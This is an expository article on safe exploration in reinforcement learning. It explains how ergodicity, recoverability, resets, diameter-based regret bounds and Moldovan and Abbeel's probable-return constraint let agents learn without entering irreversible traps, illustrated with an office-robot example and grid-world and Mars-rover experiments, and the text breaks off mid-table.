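# Ergodicity and returnability conditions in safe exploration guarantees

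## What it means to be able to return, and why exploration needs it

Safe exploration is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and collecting rewards. The agent doesn't know at first how its surroundings will respond, so it has to try things to find out, and some of what it tries may wreck it or something that matters more. People are fairly good at avoiding such harm. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a skier who keeps off a slope that ends in a valley without a lift. Similarly, a novice flying a model helicopter stays low enough that it will still land safely if the motor stops.

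Researchers have tried to prove that, under certain conditions, an artificial agent learns to do well and, with high probability, does no lasting harm while learning. These guarantees depend mostly on the conditions, most of which concern whether the agent can return to somewhere it has been or somewhere it knows to be safe.

### States, policies, regret and traps

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the route that led there. For example, a small wheeled robot on one floor of an office building might have as its four states the charging dock, the hall, the mailroom and the foot of the stairs. In each state, its actions are to stay or to move to a neighbouring place.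 The dock opens onto the hall, and the hall opens onto the mailroom and the stairs. The robot can go down the stairs but not back up. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends sorting letters in the mailroom and 0 for each step anywhere else.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy here is to go from the dock to the hall, then to the mailroom, and stay there. Over 1,000 steps it earns 998, because reaching the mailroom takes two steps.

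Regret is the reward that an agent loses compared with a reference policy, normally the optimal one. If the robot shuttles between dock and hall for 20 steps before it finds the mailroom, it earns 978 over 1,000 steps, so its regret is 20. Its regret is still 20 over 10,000 steps, so regret per step approaches zero as the run gets longer. Theorists usually say that an agent learns the environment when its total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. If the robot instead turns towards the stairs on its second step, its regret is 998 over 1,000 steps and 9,998 over 10,000, and nothing it does later can reduce the loss per step.

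The foot of the stairs is a trap, a state that permanently lowers the best attainable long-run reward. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines this precisely for finite MDPs. It assigns each state a value equal to the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy could earn from there, which is 1 in the hall and 0 at the foot of the stairs. An action avoids traps if no other action gives a higher expected value of the next state. A short cut with a 1 per cent chance of a fall down the stairs lowers that expected value from 1 to 0.99, so if a route without the risk exists, taking the short cut counts as entering a trap even when the robot doesn't fall.

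### Ergodic MDPs

In the safe-exploration literature, an MDP is ergodic if, for any two states *s* and *s′*, some policy started in *s* reaches *s′* with probability 1. The robot's building is not ergodic because no policy leads from the foot of the stairs to the hall. Installing a lift would make it ergodic. Moldovan and Abbeel informally describe an ergodic environment as one in which "any mistake can be forgiven eventually".

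The word "ergodic" has other uses, which cause confusion. Textbooks call the property just defined "communicating" and use "ergodic" primarily for Markov chains. An MDP becomes a Markov chain once its policy is fixed. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, a tutorial by Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), gives the usual definition, that a chain is ergodic if it can get from any state to any other and does not lock into a cycle. This describes behaviour under one policy. The textbook definition of an ergodic MDP is stricter, since it requires every fixed deterministic policy to end up in one and the same group of recurring states. The robot's building fails this definition even with the lift, because under the policy "stay where you are" each of the four places is its own recurring group. The tutorial is mainly about a separate question, whether the average reward along one very long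 run equals the average over many runs. From here on, "ergodic" means only that some policy leads from any state to any other.

Exploration algorithms rely on this property because many of them favour states and actions that the agent has rarely tried, often by adding a bonus to the reward for anything unfamiliar. This is sound if every state is reachable from every other, since the agent eventually sees everything and can recover from its bad choices. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption although it rarely holds in practice. They are surely right about physical machines, since a crashed helicopter does not recover on its own.

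Ergodicity, however, is a stronger condition than learning strictly needs. If the basement has a second mailroom that offers the same reward, a robot that rolls downstairs can never return but has lost almost nothing. Ryabko and Hutter (2008) build on this observation in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*. They require that the agent be able to recover high reward, whatever state it does so from. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy still attains the best long-run average reward.

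They also found that even when an agent can always recover, there may be no policy that does well in every world it might face. Consider an agent that can either work or dig. Working always gives a reward of 1. In one world, digging always gives 0. In each of the other worlds, digging starts to give 2 once the agent has done a certain minimum of work, which differs from world to world, and has then dug without a break for more steps than it has ever worked. None of these worlds contains a trap. But to learn whether digging is ever rewarded, the agent must keep trying runs of digging longer than all its work so far. In the world where digging always gives 0, each of those runs lowers its average reward to a half or less, when steady work would have given 1. If the agent gives up on such runs, it misses the reward of 2 in some other world.

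So Ryabko and Hutter add a condition on speed, requiring that the reward lost in catching up after *k* bad steps grow more slowly than *k*. They call such environments value-stable and prove that, for any countable collection of them, a single policy attains the best long-run average reward in each. Finite ergodic MDPs easily meet this condition. The expected time to get from any state to any other is finite, so an agent loses about as much reward catching up after a million bad steps as after ten. The longest expected travel time between two states, using the fastest policy for each pair, is called the diameter, and it appears directly in the regret bounds for these MDPs.

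### Two worlds and one choice

What happens without any such condition? Kosoy gives the smallest example. An agent starts in state *s₁* with two actions, *a* and *b*. In World 1, action *a* keeps it in *s₁* and earns 1 at every step, while *b* sends it to *s₂*, where it earns 0 forever whatever it does. World 2 is identical except that *a* and *b* have changed places. The agent does not know which world it is in. Over 1,000 steps, the most it can earn depends on its first action alone:

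| First action | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1,000 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 | 1,000 |

An algorithm may choose its first action at random, so let *q* be the probability that it opens with *a*. The optimal policy earns 1,000 in either world. The algorithm's expected regret is therefore at least 1,000 × (1 − *q*) in World 1 and at least 1,000 × *q* in World 2. These bounds add up to 1,000 for every *q*, so the expected regret is at least 500 in at least one of the worlds. Over *T* steps it is at least *T*/2, which means that regret grows in proportion to time, and a learning guarantee is supposed to rule that out.

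A cleverer agent would do no better, because it has seen nothing when it makes its first choice and so must behave the same way in both worlds. After that choice, it has either nothing left to learn or no use for the knowledge. Acting differs from predicting in this respect, because a forecaster who gets tomorrow's weather wrong has not changed the weather and can correct the forecast the day after.

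*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The earlier *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* describes a pair of environments in which the agent's first output sends it to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0.

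The example gives the agent no safe action to fall back on, but adding one only partly helps. Suppose a familiar action *a* gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and an untried action *b* leads permanently to either 1 per step or 0 per step. An agent that plays *a* for *t* steps and then tries *b* loses 0.5*t* in the good world because it waited, and 500 − 0.5*t* in the bad world because it tried *b*. These losses add up to 500 for every *t*, even if the agent never tries *b*. The safe action halves the damage and lets a cautious agent avoid disaster, but the agent still cannot be both cautious and close to optimal. Plaut and colleagues describe the general dilemma, in which the agent can neither neglect an unexplored action that might lead to paradise nor risk one that might lead to disaster.

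In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter considers an agent that gives every environment in a countable collection some prior weight and maximises expected reward under the weighted mixture. He proves that if any policy approaches the optimal average reward in every environment of the collection, this agent's policy does too. Such a policy exists for ergodic MDPs but not for the heaven-and-hell pair. When no such policy exists, a better algorithm cannot help, and the remedy has to change what the agent faces or what it knows.

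### What has to come from outside

No guarantee can cover both worlds as they stand, so a proof has to exclude one of them or add, before the first choice, something the example lacks. In their survey *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) likewise argue that safety guarantees in robot control can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem statement.

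The most common approach is to assume that the world has no traps. If *s₂* had an exit that led back to *s₁* in ten steps, an agent that chose wrong at first would lose about ten rewards, whether it ran for 1,000 steps or a million. Periodic resets also let the agent recover, because someone carries the robot back up the stairs after every episode. Kosoy objects on practical grounds that these approaches assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes in training are acceptable. Neither assumption is suitable for a spacecraft or a surgical robot unless a simulator can faithfully reproduce real conditions.

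Some authors instead compare the agent at each moment only with the best that anyone could do from its present position. *AIXIjs* (2017) notes that every policy then becomes optimal once the agent is in a trap, since all policies do equally well there. A robot stuck at the foot of the stairs would therefore score perfectly. For environments where mistakes can be permanent, Ryabko and Hutter offer a less misleading substitute, the average reward that remains attainable after any finite sequence of actions, however bad. They can guarantee this amount under a condition like value-stability, but in the heaven-and-hell pair it is 0.

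Prior knowledge instead rules out worlds before the agent acts. If the agent is told that *a* is safe in *s₁*, it can rule out World 2. A safe seed is a set of states or settings known to be safe at the outset. On its own, it keeps the agent safe but provides no information about the rest of the world. To explore further, the agent needs some way to judge a state before entering it. It can assume smoothness, meaning that nearby states are about equally safe, so that measurements in one state are informative about its neighbors. Moldovan and Abbeel express a related idea through correlated beliefs about different parts of the environment, and regard learning about an action before trying it as critical for safety. The agent can also use known dynamics. For example, a robot with a floor plan that marks the stairs as one-way can check for a route back before it moves.

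Kosoy argues that prior knowledge is not such a strong assumption for any task that people can already do, because somebody has the knowledge. The hard part is getting it into the machine, since much of it is intuitive and hard to write down as mathematics. A mentor can help with this. The mentor is an outside adviser whom the agent can ask to act or to show the right action. In the two-world example, the agent can learn the right action by asking a reliable mentor once.

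The last resource is a safe option to abstain, an action that earns little but never does harm. Abstaining alone does not solve the two-world problem, because an agent that abstains for all 1,000 steps at a reward of 0 avoids hell but earns no more than it would have there. Abstaining keeps the agent safe, but the information it needs to do better must come from another source.

The cases that follow differ in which of these they use. UCRL2, a learning algorithm with a well-known regret bound, assumes a world without traps. Moldovan and Abbeel start from a prior belief about the dynamics and require that the agent can probably return home. SafeOpt assumes a safe seed and smoothness. SafeMDP also assumes known dynamics and requires a safe way back, a condition that GoSafe and SEE relax. Agents that explore fully have nothing to keep them out of traps and come to harm as a result. The last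 case uses a mentor.

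## UCRL2, resets and the assumption that mistakes can be undone

Many learning algorithms with proven regret bounds explore optimistically. The agent treats a little-known action as if it led to high reward until the data rule this out. When it tries the action, it either collects that reward or corrects its model.

### Optimism in R-MAX

The simplest version is R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in *R-max* (2002). The agent keeps a model of the environment with one extra, imaginary state, where every action earns the highest possible reward forever. At first, every action in the model leads to this state. The agent computes the best plan in the model and follows it. Once it has tried an action in some state often enough, it replaces the imaginary outcome with the outcome frequencies it has observed, and plans again. Any such plan either avoids the little-known actions and is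 close to optimal, or has a fair chance of trying one and teaching the agent something. The learning has to end because the number of states and actions is finite.

The required number of trials can be very large. For example, suppose a world has 10 states and rewards between 0 and 1, and the best policy's average reward comes within 0.1 of its long-run value after 10 steps. For an error of 0.1, the published formula then requires 64 billion trials of each action in each state. The robot in the office building could not complete even five trials of going down the stairs, because it can go down only once.

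Brafman and Tennenholtz illustrate the difficulty with a state in which one action is right and the alternative leads to a state of very low value. Without prior knowledge, the agent has to try both actions to find out which is right, so it can learn to behave well there only if it can visit the state many times. They deal with this by using a lenient benchmark that scores a policy by its average reward from the worst starting state. In the robot's building, that state is the foot of the stairs, where every policy earns 0, so R-MAX meets its guarantee even if the robot goes down the stairs at the second time step. Brafman and Tennenholtz accept that their results are mainly interesting when every state is reachable from every other under any fixed policy, which is a stricter condition than ergodicity as defined earlier.

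### UCRL2 and the diameter

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) needs only ergodicity, and bounds the reward that the agent loses while it learns. Its algorithm, UCRL2, works in phases, which the paper calls "episodes" although nothing resets the agent between them. At the start of a phase, the agent estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities for each action in each state. It puts a confidence region around each estimate, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N* after *N* trials of that action in that state. Every MDP that fits inside these regions counts as plausible. The agent looks for the plausible MDP and the policy that together give the highest average reward, and follows that policy. The phase ends when the agent reaches a state where it has already taken the policy's action as often in this phase as in all earlier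 phases combined.

The regions start out very wide. With 10 states, 2 actions and a failure probability δ of 0.05, the region for an action's transitions at step 1,000 excludes nothing until the agent has tried that action about 400 times. Until then, the agent plans as if the action led to the best state.

The regret bound depends on the diameter *D*, the longest expected travel time between two states when the agent uses the fastest policy for each pair:

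*D* = max over *s* ≠ *s′* of ( min over policies π of E[steps to reach *s′* from *s* under π] )

If the robot's building had a lift that went from the foot of the stairs to the hall in one step, *D* would be 2. In a finite MDP, *D* is finite exactly when the MDP is ergodic. Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after *T* steps in an MDP with *S* states and *A* actions is at most

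34 · *D* · *S* · √( *A* · *T* · log(*T*/δ) )

This bound grows only a little faster than √*T*, so regret per step approaches zero, but the bound can take a long time to become informative. Suppose that one of 10 states is bad and that the agent, whatever it does there, gets out with probability 0.001 per step. It then spends 1,000 steps there on average, so *D* is at least 1,000. With *D* = 1,000, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, the bound is 340,000 × √(2*T* log(20*T*)). Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can have an expected regret above *T*, so the bound is informative only once it falls below *T*. That happens after about 7.5 × 10¹² steps, or some 240 years at a thousand decisions per second.

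| Chance of leaving the bad state, per step | Smallest possible *D* | Steps until the bound falls below *T* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.3 × 10⁸ |
| 0.01 | 100 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 7.5 × 10¹² |
| 0 | infinite | never |

UCRL2 may well do far better in practice than these figures, because the bound covers the worst MDP of a given size and diameter and its constants are generous. But some dependence on *D* is unavoidable. Jaksch and colleagues also show that for any algorithm, and any sizes above certain minimums, there is an MDP with diameter *D* where the expected regret is at least 0.015 × √(*DSAT*).

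The last row is the trap. From its experience in the bad state, an agent can hardly tell this case from the row above, where it has a 0.001 chance of leaving per step and is still there after 500 steps about 61 per cent of the time. Yet only the row above has a guarantee, however weak.

### Where the proof uses the diameter

With high probability, the true MDP is among the plausible ones. When it is, the model that UCRL2 picks has an average reward at least as high as the true optimum, apart from a small computational error. The regret in a phase is therefore at most the gap between the reward the model predicts and the reward the policy earns.

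Part of this gap comes from errors about rewards, which the confidence regions limit directly. The rest comes from errors about transitions, whose effect depends on how much the possible next states differ in value. If the model wrongly moves 5 percentage points of probability from a bad state to a good one, it overestimates the agent's expected value by 5 per cent of the difference in value between the two.

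Let *u*(*s*) be the highest total reward that the agent could expect over a given number of steps from *s*, under the most favourable plausible transitions and rewards. The values of *u* at any two states differ by at most *D*. An agent in *s′* can travel to *s″* in at most *D* steps on average, then carry on as if it had started there. It misses at most *D* rewards on average, each worth at most 1, so *u*(*s′*) is at least *u*(*s″*) − *D*.

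After *N* trials of an action, the transition error therefore adds at most about *D* × √(14*S* log(2*AT*/δ)/*N*) to the regret each time the action is used again. The sum of 1/√*N* over all states, actions and steps is at most a constant times √(*SAT*), and multiplying this by the remaining factors gives a bound of the published form.

The argument fails in the robot's building because no agent can travel from the foot of the stairs to the mailroom. Over *i* steps, an agent can earn a reward of *i* if it starts in the mailroom but 0 if it starts at the foot of the stairs, so the difference grows without limit as *i* increases. A small error about where an action leads can make the agent lose a fixed share of its total future reward.

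### Weaker forms of the assumption

A finite diameter requires more than the absence of traps. Suppose the building has its lift, and a fifth state represents the packing crate in which the robot was delivered. No action leads back into the crate, so *D* is infinite, although the robot loses nothing by never returning to it. Such an MDP is weakly communicating: it consists of one set of states that are all reachable from each other, plus states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. The best long-run average reward is the same from every state, so there is still no trap.

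UCRL2 can nevertheless fail in such a world. If the robot starts outside the crate, the crate stays unvisited, and the optimistic model fills it with reward and gives every poorly known action some chance of leading there. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, point out that unreachable states of this sort are common, because designers usually define the states as all combinations of a few variables. In a standard taxi simulation, the states combine the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination, and 100 of the 500 combinations can never occur. Fruit and colleagues found that the regret of the older algorithm grew linearly in this simulation. Their own algorithm, TUCRL, learned as expected. When they removed the 100 impossible states, the two did about equally well. (They shrank the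 confidence intervals to a small fraction of their theoretical size for these runs, so the experiment doesn't test the algorithms exactly as the theorems describe them.)

TUCRL temporarily rules out transitions to unvisited states. If the agent has tried an action more than about √(*t*/*SA*) times by step *t* without reaching a new state, the model assumes that the action can't lead to one. With *S* = 10 states and *A* = 2 actions, this threshold is about 224 trials at step 1,000,000. Because the threshold rises with time, the agent periodically reconsiders these transitions and wastes some steps attempting them. The regret bound has the same general form as before, but it uses the diameter of only the mutually reachable states.

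Fruit and colleagues prove that some of this waste is unavoidable. In their example, an agent can earn 0.5 per step for certain or try an action that earns 0 but has a small probability ε, possibly zero, of leading to a state where it earns 1 per step. If ε is 0, every try wastes a step, and an agent that keeps trying can't keep its regret logarithmic. But an agent that gives up early will take far too long to learn when ε is tiny but positive. No algorithm can avoid both problems, because no finite run of failures proves that a state is unreachable.

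The abstract describes TUCRL as the first algorithm to explore efficiently in any finite MDP without prior knowledge, but the paper's first assumption is that the agent can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach. Without this assumption, the claim would contradict the example of the two worlds and one choice. States the agent can't reach may be arbitrarily bad, because it will never enter them. So "non-communicating" here covers states that the agent can't enter, but not states that it can't leave. The robot's building without a lift fails the assumption.

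### Resets

Many practical problems satisfy the assumption because somebody restarts the agent. In episodic learning, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps *H*, then begins again from a new starting state. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019) uses the usual definition of regret for this setting, which is the difference in expected total reward between the optimal policy and the agent's policy from each episode's starting state, summed over episodes. If the robot starts each episode of 100 steps at the dock, the most reward it can earn in an episode is 98. Going down the stairs therefore adds at most 98 to its regret, and the robot starts the next episode back at the dock.

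Other papers assume the agent has a reset action that it can take at any time. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009), Fiechter gave the first proof that an agent can learn near-optimal behaviour in polynomial time in 1994, and that proof relied on a reset action. *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) still assumes one, which returns the agent to a state drawn from the initial distribution.

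A reset action makes the reachable part of any finite MDP ergodic. Suppose the robot can press a button that calls a caretaker, who carries it back to the dock in one step. The robot then needs three steps to get from the foot of the stairs to the mailroom, and no journey takes longer, so *D* is 3. Resetting is easy in a simulator, but in a real building it requires assuming that the caretaker restores everything that matters. He can carry the robot upstairs, but if it knocked somebody over on the way down, a complete description of the state would include the injury, which the reset does not undo.

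### Constrained MDPs

The algorithms so far treat harm as lost reward. A constrained MDP represents harm separately, through one or more costs, such as wear on a motor. The agent has to maximise reward while keeping each expected cost below a threshold. In the standard setting, the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it can't work out in advance which policies satisfy the constraints.

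Provodin, Gajane and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem without resets. They assume that some policy keeps all costs strictly below the thresholds, but the agent isn't told which. At intervals, the agent draws a model at random from its current beliefs and computes the best policy that satisfies the constraints in that model. If no policy does, it acts uniformly at random until the next draw. They prove that the expected total violation grows roughly as √*T*. A run 100 times as long may contain 10 times as much violation, though the violation per step shrinks towards zero. They also assume that the MDP is ergodic, because the agent must be able to recover from its random actions. In the hall of the robot's building, for example, choosing at random between staying, the dock, the mailroom and the stairs sends the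 robot down the stairs with probability 1/4.

Keeping violations at or near zero from the start requires further assumptions. Plaut and colleagues observe that work on constrained MDPs which allows for catastrophe assumes that the agent either knows exactly which actions are catastrophic, or has a fully safe policy and is reset periodically. For example, suppose that the agent is reset every 100 steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the expected cost per episode must not exceed 10. The agent has no data before the first episode, so any policy it picks might cost 100. If it already knows a policy with an expected cost of 4, it can try an unknown policy with probability *q* in each episode and use the known one otherwise. The expected cost is then at most 4(1 − *q*) + 100*q*, which is within the limit if *q* is at most 1/16.

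This works only because the known policy is *strictly* safe. If its cost were exactly 10, *q* would have to be 0 and the agent could never try anything else. The calculation also needs an upper limit on the harm from a bad trial, because *q* shrinks towards zero as the worst case grows. The resets help to supply this limit by ending each trial after 100 steps. They also return the agent to where the known policy is safe to use, which may not be true of the place where a failed experiment ended. The guarantee covers only the expected cost, so a single trial may still cost 100, ten times the threshold. That is tolerable if the cost measures motor wear, but if it represents the destruction of the robot, the constraint limits how often this happens without preventing it.

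### Regret measured from where the agent stands

One more way to obtain a guarantee is to change the definition of regret. UCRL2's regret compares the agent's rewards with those of an optimal policy that has followed its own path. For discounted MDPs, where a reward *k* steps away counts only γ*ᵏ* as much as an immediate one, many authors instead add up

*V*\*(*sₜ*) − *V*^π(*sₜ*)

over the states *sₜ* that the agent itself visits. Here *V*\* is the highest discounted reward attainable from a state, and *V*^π is what the agent's own behaviour can expect from there. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) calls a regret of this type a standard metric.

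Suppose the robot walks from the dock to the hall and straight down the stairs, with γ = 0.99. At the dock, the best attainable value is 98.01 and the robot's own is 0, so it incurs a regret of 98.01. In the hall it incurs another 99. At the foot of the stairs, both values are 0, so it incurs no further regret. After a million steps, its total regret is still about 197, which is practically zero per step, whereas its regret by UCRL2's measure is 999,998.

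Measuring performance from the agent's own state has advantages. Strehl and colleagues count the steps on which an agent's policy is noticeably worse than the best available from its current state, and argue that this directly measures how often the agent acts badly. Their bounds also don't depend on a diameter, which is hard to know in advance. Liu and Su (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, object that the usual benchmark, the best long-run average, is unfair over short runs. In their example, an agent must cross *N* states, each with a penalty of 1, to reach a richer region, so an agent with fewer than *N* steps left is right to stay where it is.

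The proof doesn't need the diameter because discounting already limits how much the values of states can differ. With rewards of at most 1, no state can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99, so no two states can differ by more than that, whether or not there is a path between them. When the best long-run average reward is the same from every state, as in a weakly communicating MDP, that average doesn't depend on whose states the benchmark uses. Liu and Su note that existing analyses of average-reward regret all assume at least this much.

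He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, acknowledge a weakness of measuring regret from the agent's own state. Their algorithm has close to the lowest possible regret of this kind, but they remark that an agent may enter bad states in its first few steps and, without a restart, stay stuck there. Their guarantee therefore doesn't ensure that the agent learns a good policy, which they call a fundamental limitation of online learning in discounted MDPs. Plaut and colleagues make the same criticism of asymptotic optimality, a related standard which requires only that the agent eventually act as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. They group both standards with resets and finite diameters as ways of assuming that the agent can recover from every error.

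## Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement of a probable return

UCRL2's guarantee holds only in worlds where the agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel drop this assumption and instead require the agent to explore only in ways that leave it a good chance of returning to its starting state. In an ergodic world, every policy meets this requirement, so it makes no difference.

Moldovan and Abbeel let the user pick a safety level *p*, such as 0.98, rather than demand certainty, because almost any machine has a tiny chance of being broken by an unlucky run of events.

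### What counts as a safe policy

The agent starts in a home state *s₀*. It doesn't know the transition probabilities, but it has a belief, which is a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in, and it updates this belief as it observes more. It sets out under an exploration policy π_o. At a random time *T* somebody recalls it, perhaps because it is low on fuel, and it switches to a return policy π_r. The exploration policy is safe at level *p* if there is a return policy for which

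E[ Pr( the agent reaches *s₀* from *S_T* under π_r ) ] ≥ *p*

Here *S_T* is the agent's state when the recall comes. The expectation averages over the belief, the agent's path and the recall time. Moldovan and Abbeel assume for convenience that the recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, so the agent has about 100 steps on average when γ = 0.99.

Suppose the office robot's home is the dock, and the robot assigns a 90 per cent probability to there being a lift up from the foot of the stairs. Its policy is to go straight down and stay there. With γ = 0.99, there is a 0.98 probability that the robot is at the foot of the stairs when it is recalled, and a 0.02 probability that it is still at the dock or in the hall. The best return policy is to try the lift, so the robot's chance of getting home is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.90. The original policy is therefore safe at *p* = 0.9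 but not at *p* = 0.98.

### Why simpler definitions fail

Safety has to be a property of policies rather than of individual states. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which no list of safe states would be enough to keep the agent safe. Two policies begin with the same action and enter the same state. One is safe at level 0.8, while the other keeps repeating a risky action and ends up, with probability 1, in a state that has no exit. Similarly, suppose the office robot has a 1 per cent chance of slipping down the stairs each time it sweeps the landing. The probability that it is still upstairs is 0.99 after one sweep but only 0.37 after 100, so whether the landing is safe depends on how often the policy goes there.

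The definition requires a single return policy that gets home with high enough probability across all the possible worlds together. Requiring only that some way home exist in each world would be too weak, as a counterexample shows. The agent can go to a state from which the way home leads through state U in one world and through state L in the other, and it considers the two worlds equally likely. It knows that a way home exists but not which one it is. If a wrong turning is final, no return policy gets home with a probability above 0.5. The requirement of a single policy is fairly strict, because the agent has to fix π_r in advance and can't adapt it to what it learns on the way out.

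Checking safety in a model that averages the transition probabilities over the belief can overstate the chance of return, because the average model treats a fixed but unknown fact as a new coin toss at every step. Suppose a door either always opens or never does, each with probability 0.5. In the average model, it opens on half of all attempts, so an agent gets through within ten attempts with probability 0.999. The true probability is 0.5, however often the agent pushes. Moldovan and Abbeel make this point with a three-state example. They criticise earlier safe-exploration methods for relying on the best estimate of the transition probabilities and ignoring how uncertain it is.

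### Why the exact problem is hard

Moldovan and Abbeel prove in their first theorem that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The proof translates a well-known problem of this kind, 3SAT, into a question about exploration. 3SAT asks whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*". In the MDP, the agent's home is a state D, and the policy in question goes from D to another state, S, and waits there. The way back from S to D passes through the clauses one by one. At each clause the agent picks one of three states, one for each alternative, and can move on only if that alternative is true. The agent believes that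 all assignments are equally likely.

With *k* variables, there are 2ᵏ assignments. If one of them satisfies every clause, a return policy that picks the alternatives true under that assignment gets home with probability at least 1/2ᵏ. If none does, no return policy ever gets home. Any method that can decide whether waiting at S is safe at *p* = 1/2ᵏ can therefore solve 3SAT.

Strictly, this proves only that judging a given policy is hard. Whether *any* safe policy exists is trivial to decide in this MDP, because the agent can stay at D, which is perfectly safe. The proof easily extends to that question if we remove the option of staying at D and assume that the recall comes after at least one step.

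The problem is hard because the agent is uncertain about the dynamics. In a 2011 workshop version of the paper, Moldovan and Abbeel point out that if the agent knows the transition probabilities, the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

### A penalty for uncertainty

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore solve a stricter problem that is easier to compute. They use the average model after all, but add a correction wherever the agent is unsure what an action does. For action *a* in state *s*, the correction is

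σ(*s*, *a*) = sum over *s′* of E[ min( 0, *P*(*s′*) − *P̄*(*s′*) ) ]

where *P*(*s′*) is the probability that the action leads to *s′*, which differs from one possible world to another, and *P̄*(*s′*) is its average under the belief. If the agent knows exactly what the action does, σ is 0. Otherwise σ is negative and works as a penalty. (The statement of the theorem in the conference proceedings has "max" in place of "min", which would turn the penalty into a bonus. The longer version with the appendix has "min".)

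Their second theorem covers any quantity whose expected total lies between 0 and 1 in every possible world, such as the probability of getting home. For such a quantity, the total in the average model, with the penalty σ added at every step, is never higher than the true expected total under the belief. An agent that keeps this penalised total above *p* therefore also satisfies the original condition.

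The proof starts from an exact correction. For each next state and each possible world, it multiplies the error *P* − *P̄* by the chance of getting home from that state in that world, then averages the products over the belief. To compute this, the agent would need to know the chance of getting home in every possible world. But because that chance lies between 0 and 1, each product is at least min(0, *P* − *P̄*), which doesn't depend on the chance of getting home.

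If the agent in the door example thinks the door works with probability 0.8, the penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt. The average model predicts 1.25 attempts, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the lower bound on the chance of getting through is 0.6, compared with a true chance of 0.8. The bound is valid, but it allows a risk of failure of up to 0.4, twice the true risk of 0.2. Half of the penalty covers the case where the door opens and going through it leaves the agent worse off, which can't happen here. Moldovan and Abbeel also found in their experiments that the penalty was twice as large as necessary.

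With the penalty in place, the computation splits into two steps. The agent first finds the return policy with the best penalised chance of getting home from every state. This is an ordinary MDP with a reward of 1 for reaching home, and its solution gives each state a value *v*(*s*), which is a lower bound on the probability of return. Then the agent looks for the exploration policy that collects the most reward and exploration bonus, subject to

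E[ sum over *t* of γᵗ · ( (1 − γ) · *v*(*Sₜ*) + γ · σ(*Sₜ*, *Aₜ*) ) ] ≥ *p*

The factor γᵗ(1 − γ) is the probability that the recall comes at step *t*, so the terms with *v* add up to an average chance of getting home. The terms with σ account for uncertainty about where the actions on the way out lead. This second step is a constrained MDP, and linear programming solves both steps. The bonus can come from R-MAX or any other method that uses one.

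The solution often chooses at random between several actions, which sometimes led to aimless wandering in the experiments. The agent therefore takes the safest of the proposed actions. After one step it updates its belief and plans again.

### Grid worlds

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method on grids in which every square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can move to a neighbouring square only if that square is at most one level higher, so it can drop down a cliff but can't climb back up. When it enters a square, it sees the heights of all surrounding squares, and it treats the five heights as equally likely for any square it hasn't seen. It knows the climbing rule from the start and has to learn only the map. The bonus for a move is proportional to the number of unseen squares the move would reveal.

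Before it had seen the whole map, the agent without the constraint dropped into places it couldn't leave. The constrained agent avoided irreversible moves and saw the whole map. In one grid, it first refused a move because it knew of no way back, then found the move was safe after seeing more of the map.

In another grid, the penalty makes the agent more cautious than *p* requires. A move east is reversible unless one unseen square has a specific height out of five possible heights, so the true probability of return is 0.8. The agent made this move only when *p* was 0.6 or lower, the same figure as in the door calculation.

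In random grids from 10 × 10 to 40 × 40 squares, the constrained agent also uncovered a larger fraction of the map than the unconstrained ones, which could get stuck in pits and stop exploring. Moldovan and Abbeel call this result somewhat counter-intuitive, since a constraint normally reduces performance.

### The simulated rover on Mars

The larger experiment simulates a rover modelled on the Mars Science Laboratory, in an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km. Signals from Earth take 16.6 minutes to arrive, so the rover needs to plan some of its route itself. The model divides the area into 5,000 squares, each 20 metres wide, and uses height data from HiRISE, a high-resolution imaging experiment. The rover can descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but can only climb slopes of up to 5 degrees. Between adjacent squares, it can descend 20 metres but climb only 1.75 metres, so it can easily enter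 a crater that it can't leave.

The rover explored for 15,000 steps at each setting. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much this reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, using the entropy of its height model.

| Safety level *p* | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
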